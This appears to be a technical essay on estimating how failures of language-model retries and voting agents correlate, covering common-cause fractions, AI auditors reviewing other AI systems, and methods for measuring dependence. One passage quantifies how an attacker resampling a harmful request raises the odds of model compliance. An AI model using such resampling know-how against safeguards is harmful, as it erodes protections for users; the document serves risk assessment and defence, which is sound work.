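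Swain and Guttmann's general method lets each failure probability depend only on the action just before it. If every attempt has the same basic failure probability and the same level of dependence on the previous one, the probability that a retry fails after a failure is constant. They acknowledge that this simplification is "not entirely valid" but consider more precision unwarranted given the uncertainty in the basic error rates. They may be right for ordinary human errors, but the error from this simplification grows with each retry.

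They also departed from the rule when they had a better estimate. In one example, a technician has a 1% chance of setting up test equipment wrongly, which would make three instruments seem to need adjustment. Swain and Guttmann assume that the technician always adjusts the first instrument and has a 10% chance of adjusting the second without becoming suspicious. They reason that a technician who does so will certainly adjust the third. The chance of getting all three wrong is therefore 0.01 × 1 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.001. As with a model's repeated failures, the technician's earlier behaviour is evidence about what will happen next.

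In an appendix to the handbook, R. G. Easterling, a statistician at Sandia National Laboratories, describes a method that suits retries better. The analyst lists the conditions that two actions might share, such as the skill of the operator, calculates the chance that both actions fail under each condition, and averages the results. For a language model, the shared condition is the task. In World C, this calculation gave a 10.1% chance of three failures, compared with 9.4% from a constant conditional probability and 11.0% from the Beta model.

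### The common-cause fraction

Engineers who analyse redundant equipment often use an even simpler model than the Beta model. It divides a component's failures into those that happen independently and those caused by events that disable every copy at once, such as a fire or a shared design fault. The common-cause fraction, or beta factor, is the share of failures caused by such events. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) describes this model as the default in IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, and gives typical fractions of 1–10% for well-designed redundant equipment.

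Let c be the common-cause fraction. A common-cause event then happens with probability cp. If no such event happens, each attempt fails independently with probability r = p(1 − c)/(1 − cp), which keeps its total failure probability at p. All n attempts fail with probability

cp + (1 − cp)rⁿ

As n grows, this levels off at cp, however many attempts there are. Working out the correlation between two attempts gives

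ρ = c(1 − p) / (1 − cp)

When failures are rare, ρ and c are nearly equal. If c = 0.5, ρ is 0.50 at p = 0.01, 0.47 at p = 0.1 and 0.33 at p = 0.5.

When one language model attempts tasks repeatedly, the common-cause events are tasks that it always fails. If the other tasks are all equally hard, the common-cause model is exact. It also gives the highest probability of every attempt failing for any mix of tasks with the same p and ρ. The table again uses p = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, which requires a common-cause fraction of 0.53.

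| Attempts that all fail | Independence | Constant conditional probability (lowest) | Beta model | Common-cause model (highest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.055 | 0.055 | 0.055 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.030 | 0.039 | 0.053 |
| 5 | 0.00001 | 0.009 | 0.024 | 0.053 |
| 10 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.0005 | 0.013 | 0.053 |

For two attempts, ρ is enough to calculate the risk. For three, it leaves some uncertainty, and for ten, the highest and lowest risks consistent with ρ differ by a factor of more than 100. As with coverage, the risk after many retries depends mostly on how many tasks the model always fails.

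*Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) uses a related model in which a shared event can also make all the attempts succeed. In that model, ρ equals the probability of a shared event, whatever p is. With the same p and ρ, all three attempts fail 5.05% of the time, close to the common-cause result.

Evidence from different models suggests that estimates based on pairwise correlation can understate how often all the models in a group fail together. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), all 67 language models tested got the same 17 of 330 MATH-500 problems wrong, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to the correlation between every pair of models predicted only 2.3%, and another that allowed more clustering of failures predicted 2.6%. Both predictions fall below the observed rate's uncertainty interval of 3.0% to 8.1%. Some of the 17 problems may have wrong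 answer keys, which would also cause every model to be marked wrong.

The common-cause fraction may be much higher for AI reviewers than for equipment. *Who Audits Whom* gives a range of 0.5–5% for electronic systems with deliberately different designs, and calculates a fraction about ten times larger even for models from seven vendors.

### Three voting agents and a voter that can fail

*More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) includes the common-cause fraction in a fault model of three AI agents. The agents extract a chemical's official hazard statements, such as a warning that it is flammable, from European Chemicals Agency web pages. A voting program keeps each statement that a majority of the agents report. The agents ran on GPT-5-mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model.

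Their main addition is a voter that can itself fail. If it fails with probability v, and at least two agents fail with probability Φ, then

P(system fails) = v + (1 − v)Φ

Extra agents can reduce Φ but not v. The study calculates Φ by treating a fraction of the best agent's failures as common to all three agents and the rest as independent.

Each agent processed nine chemicals ten times. On chemicals with more than one hazard statement, GPT-5-mini failed in 0 of 70 runs, Gemini in 7 of 69, and Qwen in 30 of 70. The table shows estimated failure probabilities, assuming that 80% of requests concern such chemicals. The ranges reflect different prior assumptions about the agents' reliability and exclude sampling error.

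| System | Common-cause fraction | Voter failure probability | System failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini alone | – | – | 0.1–3.6% |
| Gemini alone | – | – | 8.2–12.6% |
| Three agents | 0 | 0 | 3.5–6.1% |
| Three agents | 1 | 0 | 3.5–7.1% |
| Three agents | 0 | 5% | 8.3–10.8% |
| Three agents | 1 | 5% | 8.3–11.8% |

The vote protected against the weakest agent but was not clearly better than GPT-5-mini alone. If the voter failed 5% of the time, the vote would lose most of its advantage over Gemini.

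The common-cause fraction made little difference here, but only because it applied to the failures of the best agent, which almost never failed. Most of the estimated risk came from the two weaker agents failing on the same request. The fraction matters more for three attempts by one model with a failure rate of 10%. If the vote fails whenever at least two attempts fail, the system fails 2.8% of the time with no common causes and 5.8% of the time with a fraction of one half. Adding a voter that fails 5% of the time raises the 5.8% to 10.5%, slightly worse than a single attempt.

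The experiment is too small to show how often these agents fail together. Tunctürk and colleagues assumed a range of values for the common-cause fraction and the voter's failure probability rather than measuring them. If Gemini and Qwen had failed independently, both would have been expected to fail in about three runs, but this never happened. Gemini's failures were concentrated on one of the seven chemicals and Qwen's on three others, so there was a 57% chance of no overlap even if the two sets of chemicals were unrelated. When the analysis counted chemicals instead of runs, the estimates for the three-agent system and GPT-5-mini overlapped.

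The actual vote failed only once in 90 runs. A server error had removed Gemini's answer, so the two remaining agents had to agree, but Qwen omitted a statement. The fault model did not include this situation. A risk model of retries needs to cover the program that combines or checks the answers, including how it handles a missing attempt.

### Which way the error runs

Assuming independence understates the risk when harm requires every attempt to fail, as when several runs of a model review the same code or a system has a fixed number of tries to complete a safety-critical task. If one failure is enough to cause harm, assuming independence and using the average rate overstates the risk. Examples include a loss caused by a single wrong payment out of ten, or an attacker who needs a model to comply with a harmful request only once. In *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based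 Security Agents*, Li (2026) proves both results for positively dependent failures.

When failures are rare, the two errors differ greatly in size. The table shows three attempts with p = 0.01 and ρ = 0.5, using the Beta model.

| Harm occurs if | Assuming independence | With dependence | Error from assuming independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three attempts fail | 0.000001 | 0.0034 | 3,400 times too low |
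| At least one attempt fails | 0.030 | 0.018 | 1.6 times too high |

Swain and Guttmann found the same asymmetry in an example with three human tasks. Going from low to high dependence raised the chance of failing all three from about 0.0002 to 0.01, but only slightly lowered the chance of failing at least one, from 0.06 to 0.055.

The overestimate is larger when there are many attempts and the event is fairly common. Suppose a model complies with 10% of harmful requests on average, ρ is 0.5, and an attacker makes each request ten times. The chance that the model complies at least once is 65% if the attempts are independent, but 26% under the Beta model. The expected number of harmful answers is one per request in both cases, so the total expected harm is the same if each answer does additional harm. With dependence, the harmful answers are concentrated on fewer requests, averaging almost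 four for each request that succeeds at least once.

The lower figure is also an average over requests. If the model complies with a particular request half the time, at least one of ten fresh attempts will succeed 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can find such requests has much better odds than the average suggests.

The chance that at least one of several events happens is also never more than the sum of their probabilities, however the events depend on each other. For ten attempts with a 0.1% failure rate, this limit is 1%, almost the same as the answer under independence. For the attacker above, the limit is ten times 10%, or 100%, which gives no information.

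Subtracting measured overlaps between pairs of attempts can lower this limit, but Li shows that with three or more events, subtracting all of them gives a figure too low to serve as an upper limit. With three attempts, p = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, the sum is 0.30 and each pair fails together with probability 0.055. Subtracting all three overlaps gives 0.135, which is below the Beta model's answer of 0.174. Li's safe alternative subtracts only the overlaps of enough pairs to link all the events without forming a loop. In this example that is two pairs, so the upper limit is 0.19.

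Steps within one long run are harder to analyse than fresh attempts because each step can change the next. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) starts from the usual calculation, which assumes that steps are independent. If each step is correct 99% of the time, the chance of a run without errors falls below one half at 69 steps. Dependence can make the true chance higher or lower, and a run can still succeed if the agent corrects its mistakes. The paper also reports that a coding agent's edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. Task difficulty may explain part of that gap, and the failed edit may also have made the next one harder.

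Many real systems combine both situations. Suppose an agent must complete five steps and has three attempts at each. Each attempt fails with probability p = 0.1, and attempts at the same step have correlation ρ = 0.5. The run fails if any step fails three times. If all attempts were independent, the run would fail 0.5% of the time. Under the Beta model, each step fails 3.85% of the time, so the run fails 17.8% of the time if the steps are independent of each other. If the same runs are hard at every step, the rate is lower, but it can't be below 3.85%. Assuming full independence therefore understates the risk in this example, because ignoring dependence between retries lowers the estimate by more than ignoring dependence between steps raises it.

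## What dependence level should be assumed, and how can it be measured?

Published risk models give little help in choosing a dependence level for retries. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, estimate yearly harm from four factors: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each one makes, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage per success. The method includes attempts only as a count, and it combines an attacker's different routes to the same goal as if they were independent. Murray and colleagues acknowledge this kind of simplification as a limitation.

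The simplification doesn't affect the expected number of successful attacks. But the method also estimates the chance of at least one successful attack in a year, and that chance changes with dependence.

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) apply the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. They measure an AI system's capability by the hardest benchmark task it completes in a single attempt. Experts then estimate the chance that each step of an attack succeeds, given that the previous step succeeded. One estimate can cover several tries at a step, so the experts account for any dependence between tries within that estimate and don't quantify it separately.

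Other models do not assume a specific dependence level. Tunctürk and colleagues try common-cause fractions from 0 to 1 without recommending a value, and *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* treats ρ as something to measure.

The closest thing to a stated level is in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, which assigns common-cause fractions to an AI auditor that reviews another AI system:

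| Auditor | Common-cause fraction |
|---|---|
| Same model | 0.90 |
| Different version of the model | 0.70 |
| Model from a different vendor | 0.46 |
| No shared learned component, such as a fixed rule-based check | 0.05 |

At a fraction of 0.90, the auditor would catch about a tenth of the faults the first system missed. The paper derives the 0.46 from Kohli's panel of nine judges and takes the 0.05 from the range for electronics in IEC 61508. The other two values are assumptions. All four describe a reviewer, which does a different task from the system it reviews, so they don't transfer directly to retries.

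AI standards and developers' own safety cases may set other figures, so an analyst working under one of these documents should check it first. Quantified safety cases need particular care because simple ways of combining their arguments often assume independence, according to Murray, Barrett and colleagues.

### Default levels for retries

The defaults in this table are inferences from the measured correlations, not published guidance.

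| Situation | Dependence level | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh attempts with the same model, prompt and information | High | 0.5 |
| Settings that make the model nearly deterministic | Complete | 1 |
| Failures caused by missing knowledge or a misread instruction | Complete | 1 |
| Any claim of lower dependence | As measured on the tasks in question | Measured value |

High dependence is a reasonable starting assumption because most measured values of ρ lie between 0.4 and 0.7. It also does the least harm if it is wrong. Suppose a model fails 1% of its attempts, and harm occurs if two attempts both fail. The next table compares the estimated risk at each assumed level of dependence with the true risk for three possible values of ρ.

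| Assumed level | Estimated chance that both fail | If ρ is really 0.2 | If ρ is really 0.5 | If ρ is really 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.01% | 21 times too low | 50 times too low | 70 times too low |
| Low | 0.06% | 3.5 times too low | 8.5 times too low | 12 times too low |
| Moderate | 0.15% | 1.4 times too low | 3.3 times too low | 4.6 times too low |
| High | 0.51% | 2.4 times too high | correct | 1.4 times too low |
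| Complete | 1% | 4.8 times too high | 2 times too high | 1.4 times too high |

With two attempts, assuming high dependence can underestimate the chance that both fail by at most a factor of two, because both can't fail more often than a single attempt does.

With three or more attempts, ρ alone no longer determines the risk that all of them fail. A cautious analyst can ignore any attempts after the second, because all the attempts fail together no more often than the first two both fail. This holds however the attempts depend on one another. With a 10% failure rate and a ρ of 0.5, the rule gives a risk of 5.5%, close to the worst case of 5.3% for three fresh attempts.

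Assuming high dependence is cautious only if harm requires every attempt to fail. If a single failure is enough to cause harm, assuming independence is more cautious, as Li showed.

Assuming complete dependence means treating a retry as certain to fail if the first attempt failed. This assumption fits a system that returns stored answers, and it often fits one run at temperature 0. In the study by Tunctürk and colleagues, Qwen ran at temperature 0 and failed all ten runs on three chemicals but never failed on the other six. Gemini, also at temperature 0, failed seven of its ten runs on one chemical and passed the other three runs. An analyst should therefore check whether outputs repeat before assuming complete dependence at temperature 0 or ruling it out at a higher temperature.

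Missing knowledge and misread instructions have a similar effect because every attempt starts with the same gap or wording. In Rupawalla's banking task, fifteen failed attempts by two models all had the same wrong payments. Assuming complete dependence is too pessimistic for multiple-choice questions, though, since a model that doesn't know the answer may still guess it on a second try.

None of these levels applies to a retry that keeps the failed attempt in its context. *Why Retrying Fails* (2026) models agents whose error rate rises after a failure because the failed attempt remains in the conversation. In that model, clearing the context before a retry always reduces the number of attempts needed. But a helpful error message in the context can lower the error rate, so this kind of retry needs its own measurement.

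### The case for assuming less

Some measured correlations are well below 0.5. Grok 4.7 had values of 0.12 and 0.22 on the two sets of banking tasks, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro had 0.17 on hard operations research problems. A lower default would make sense for a recognisable kind of model or task if values like these were typical of it, but so far they aren't typical of any. On the banking tasks where Grok had a ρ of 0.12, GPT-6.1 Sol had 0.75, and an analyst could not have predicted from the tasks which value to expect.

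A better argument is that fresh attempts are independent given the task's own success rate. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) uses this assumption for a system that retries each step of a long calculation until a checker accepts the result. If the checker rejects an attempt with probability r, all R attempts at a step fail with probability r^R. This is correct when r is the rejection rate for that step. If r is the highest rejection rate at any step, the formula doesn't underestimate the chance of failure, but it can if r is an average over easy and hard steps.

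Zero dependence is therefore the right assumption for a task that recurs often enough to have its own record. If a company runs the same report every night and the model has failed 20 of the last 200 runs, two new attempts have about a 1% chance of both failing, provided that the input is the same each time.

Dependence also matters less when failures are common and the system takes a vote. Bhardwaj and colleagues give an example with three agents that each succeed 61% of the time. A majority vote fails 33.8% of the time if the agents are independent and about 37% of the time in one scenario that matches the dependence they measured, a difference that may not matter for a rough estimate.

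The boldest claim appears in *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), which proposes voting among many agents to reach 3.4 failures per million. It states that eleven agents with a 5% error rate can tolerate an error correlation of about 0.99. The claim contradicts the paper's own model, in which the vote fails at the single-agent rate with probability ρ and at the independent rate otherwise:

P(vote fails) = ρp + (1 − ρ)P_ind

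With a ρ of 0.99, this gives 4.95%, practically the same as one agent. The mistake is in the rearranged formula, which is meant to give the highest tolerable ρ but actually gives the lowest tolerable value of 1 − ρ. Even with no correlation, eleven agents would fail 5.8 times per million and miss the target. Thirteen would reach it only if ρ were below about 0.00005.

### Measuring dependence with two runs

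A team can measure dependence by running each task twice:

1. Choose tasks that represent the intended use.
2. Run each task twice from a clean start, with the prompt, settings and tools that the real system will have.
3. Count the tasks that failed on the first attempt, and how many of those failed again.
4. Divide the second number by the first. The result, c, estimates the chance that a retry fails after a failure.
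5. To get the correlation, subtract the part that chance alone would produce:

ρ = (c − p) / (1 − p)

Suppose 50 tasks fail on the first attempt and 30 of them fail again on a retry. The estimate of c is 0.60, with a 95% margin of error of about 0.14. If the overall failure rate p is 1%, ρ is also about 0.60. If p is 50%, ρ is only 0.20, because half of the retries would fail even if the attempts were independent.

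The precision depends on the number of first failures, so rare failures require many tasks. This table assumes that c is near 0.6.

| First failures | 95% margin for c | Tasks needed if 10% fail | Tasks needed if 1% fail | Tasks needed if 0.1% fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | ±0.19 | 250 | 2,500 | 25,000 |
| 50 | ±0.14 | 500 | 5,000 | 50,000 |
| 100 | ±0.10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 200 | ±0.07 | 2,000 | 20,000 | 200,000 |

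Two changes reduce the sampling needed for this measurement. The first is to use the failures from both runs. Because the two runs are interchangeable, c can also be estimated as twice the number of tasks that failed both times, divided by the total number of failures across the two runs. If 20 further tasks failed only on the second run, the estimate is still (2 × 30)/100 = 0.60, but the margin shrinks from 0.14 to about 0.11.

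With 5,000 tasks and a 1% failure rate, retrying only the tasks that failed takes about 5,050 runs, compared with 10,000 for running every task twice. The saved runs can be used to retry each failed task several more times, which shows how many tasks fail every time. The risk that a task still fails after many attempts depends mostly on those tasks, so retrying 50 failed tasks ten times each is more useful for estimating it than retrying 500 once each.

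The lower the assumed level of dependence, the more evidence it needs. If 12 tasks fail on the first attempt and two of them fail again, the 95% interval for c runs from 2% to 48%, which just excludes high dependence when failures are rare. Low dependence is much harder to establish. Even if none of 50 failed tasks fails again, c could be as high as 7%, while low dependence implies about 5% plus the basic failure rate. A cautious analyst would use the upper end of the interval, not the estimate itself, when calculating redundancy.

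### Which tasks to count, and how to weight them

One overall figure for c can mislead if the test has a different mix of tasks from the real system. Suppose a model does two types of task:

| Task type | One attempt fails | Both attempts fail | Retry fails after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 2% | 0.43% | 22% |
| Difficult | 20% | 13.6% | 68% |

If the test contains equal numbers of routine and difficult tasks, a retry after a failure fails 64% of the time. If 95% of real tasks are routine, it fails 38% of the time. The analyst has to weight the first two columns by expected use and then divide one result by the other. Weighting the last column directly would give 24%, which is too low because difficult tasks account for a larger share of failures than of tasks.

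Engineers call the expected mix of tasks an operational profile. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, include this profile in HIP-LLM, a method for estimating reliability, which they define as the chance that a model completes a given number of future tasks without a failure. The method divides tasks into domains, such as law and coding, and each domain into subdomains, such as Python and C++. It uses results from one subdomain to inform estimates for others in the same domain, but treats separate domains as independent. It starts from a range of prior assumptions, so it produces a range of failure probabilities.

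HIP-LLM treats every task as a new, independent draw from the profile, run in a fresh session, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues exclude agents whose later tasks depend on earlier ones. The method therefore does not model retries, which are second attempts at the same draw. It can supply the basic failure rate p for each type of task, but estimating c requires repeated runs of the same task.

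Repeated runs of a task also provide less evidence than the same number of runs on different tasks. Liu treats the pair of results from each task as one observation when calculating a confidence region for average accuracy and the chance that both attempts succeed. Treating repeated runs as independent can make the evidence look far stronger than it is. In the chemical study by Tunctürk and colleagues, GPT-5-mini made no errors. They estimated that its failure probability was at most 3.6% when they counted every run separately, but at most 33.5% when they counted each of the nine chemicals once.

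The same issue affects safety tests that repeat a prompt many times. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) adapts a method from electronics, where engineers use heat and vibration to expose faults early. For a language model, the stress is a higher sampling temperature or a reworded prompt. The test draws up to 100 answers to each safety-related prompt and counts any unsafe or incoherent answer as a failure.

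Running each prompt many times finds failures that ordinary benchmarks miss. If a model fails on a prompt 5% of the time, three runs will show no failure 86% of the time, but a hundred runs will show none only 0.6% of the time. A companion paper, *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026), reports failure rates of 5.5% at temperature 0, 6.8% at 0.7 and 7.6% at 1.0 for one model, with 100 answers per prompt.

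Broadwater treats every answer as an independent trial, and warns that correlation from causes such as shared server conditions would make the results look more certain than they are. Independence is a fair assumption for answers to one prompt. But when a test averages over prompts, differences in their failure rates also lead it to understate the uncertainty, even if the server has no effect. Suppose a test draws 100 answers to each of 225 prompts and finds a failure rate of 5.5%. If all 22,500 answers were independent, the 95% margin would be 0.3 percentage points. With a ρ of 0.5, the answers carry as much information as about 446 independent ones, and the margin is 2.1 points. Comparisons between temperatures are less affected if they use the same prompts.

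ρ should be measured again for each new model, because an upgrade can raise or lower it even if accuracy improves. Bhardwaj and colleagues limit their reliability guarantees to the task mix, model versions and agent arrangement they tested. A model can also change without the user deciding to switch. Tunctürk and colleagues, for example, called GPT-5-mini and Gemini by general names that don't specify a dated version.

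A team that checks the figures every week and stops when they look good will be overconfident if it uses ordinary confidence intervals, which are designed for a number of tasks chosen in advance. Bhardwaj and colleagues provide a test that remains valid whenever the team stops.

### Why common failures may not predict rare ones

A ρ measured on ordinary mistakes may be wrong for the rare failures that matter most in a risk assessment. A model that makes a dangerous error on one attempt in a thousand might make it at random, in which case a retry almost always avoids it. Or it might make the error every time on one task in a thousand, in which case a retry never helps. Either could be true of a model with a ρ of 0.5 for ordinary mistakes on the same tasks, because dangerous errors and ordinary mistakes can have different causes.

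Extrapolated failure rates can be badly wrong, as comparisons of different models show. The dependence models fitted in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* underestimated shared failures on MATH-500, and by more on the hardest MATH problems. All 67 language models were wrong on 13 of those 298 problems, or 4.4%, about eight times the rate that one fitted dependence model predicted. Faulty answer keys may again explain part of the gap. Retries by a single model might behave differently, but the rare cases where all of them fail are just as hard to predict from how often pairs of them fail together.

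Bhardwaj and colleagues show that several common measures of dependence, including the correlation between failures, are limited by how often each agent fails. When failure rates differ between two pairs of agents, these measures can rank the less dependent pair as more dependent. It's therefore unsafe to apply a ρ measured in a test with 30% failures to a system with 0.1% failures.

The most direct way to measure dependence is to collect rare failures and retry them. A company with 50 recorded incidents can rerun each one twenty times from its original starting point, for a total of only 1,000 runs. The result applies to recorded failures, and unnoticed ones may repeat more or less often. Finding new rare failures takes many samples, although Kim, Gu and colleagues reduced the number needed on arithmetic problems by sampling the failure-prone inputs more often.

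If a model completes 5,000 tasks without an error, its failure rate is probably below 0.06%, but there are no failures to retry, so the test gives no information about c. High dependence is still a sensible central assumption, and complete dependence is the cautious one. For two attempts, the choice between them changes the estimated risk by at most a factor of two.

### Bounds that assume no form of dependence

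Bhardwaj and colleagues developed a method in August 2026 for systems in which several agents must all succeed. Without any information about dependence, the lowest possible chance that m agents all succeed is the sum of their success rates minus (m − 1), or zero if that is negative. For four agents that each succeed 75% of the time, this minimum is zero, which provides no useful guarantee.

The method narrows this range with measurements of how often agents succeed together:

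1. Run all the agents on the same tasks, and record how often each agent, each pair and each group of three succeeds.
2. Calculate a confidence interval for each of these rates, wide enough that all of them are probably correct at once.
3. Consider every possible pattern of success and failure. Four agents have 16 patterns.
4. Use linear programming, a standard method of optimisation, to find the probabilities of these patterns that fit all the intervals and make complete success as unlikely as possible.

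The optimisation gives a minimum success rate that holds at the chosen confidence level for any form of dependence, as long as the tasks are independent draws from the same population. On data from four agents, the minimum was 24.6% using measurements of single agents and pairs, and 41.2% after adding groups of three. A team that has run the whole system from start to finish can skip the optimisation and count how often the system succeeded.

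The same approach works for retries, with failures in place of successes. Suppose each of three attempts fails 10% of the time and each pair fails together 5.5% of the time. With no other assumption, the chance that all three fail is between 1% and 5.5%. If each attempt starts fresh, so that attempts at any given task are independent of one another, the range narrows to 3.0% to 5.3%.

A more familiar approach is to fit a dependence model to the data and calculate a confidence interval from it. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that this can fail completely, and that more data makes the failure worse. In their example, each of three agents succeeds 60% of the time, and each pair succeeds together 46.5% of the time. A Gaussian copula, a standard dependence model, implies that all three succeed 39.2% of the time when fitted to these rates. But under another pattern of dependence with exactly the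 same single and paired success rates, all three succeed only 33.0% of the time.

If the second pattern is the true one, the estimate is 6.2 percentage points too high, and running more tasks shrinks the margin of error without correcting this bias. If the margin is ten points with 100 tasks, the interval contains the true value. With 10,000 tasks the margin is one point, so the interval excludes the true value, and the team can't detect the error from the single and paired results.

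The warning also applies to the Beta model of task difficulty, which gives 39.3% from the same figures. For fresh attempts by one model, the true value could be from 36.1% to 42.0%, and further pairs of runs would never narrow that range. Running each task a third time would narrow it, because the team could then count how often all three attempts succeed.
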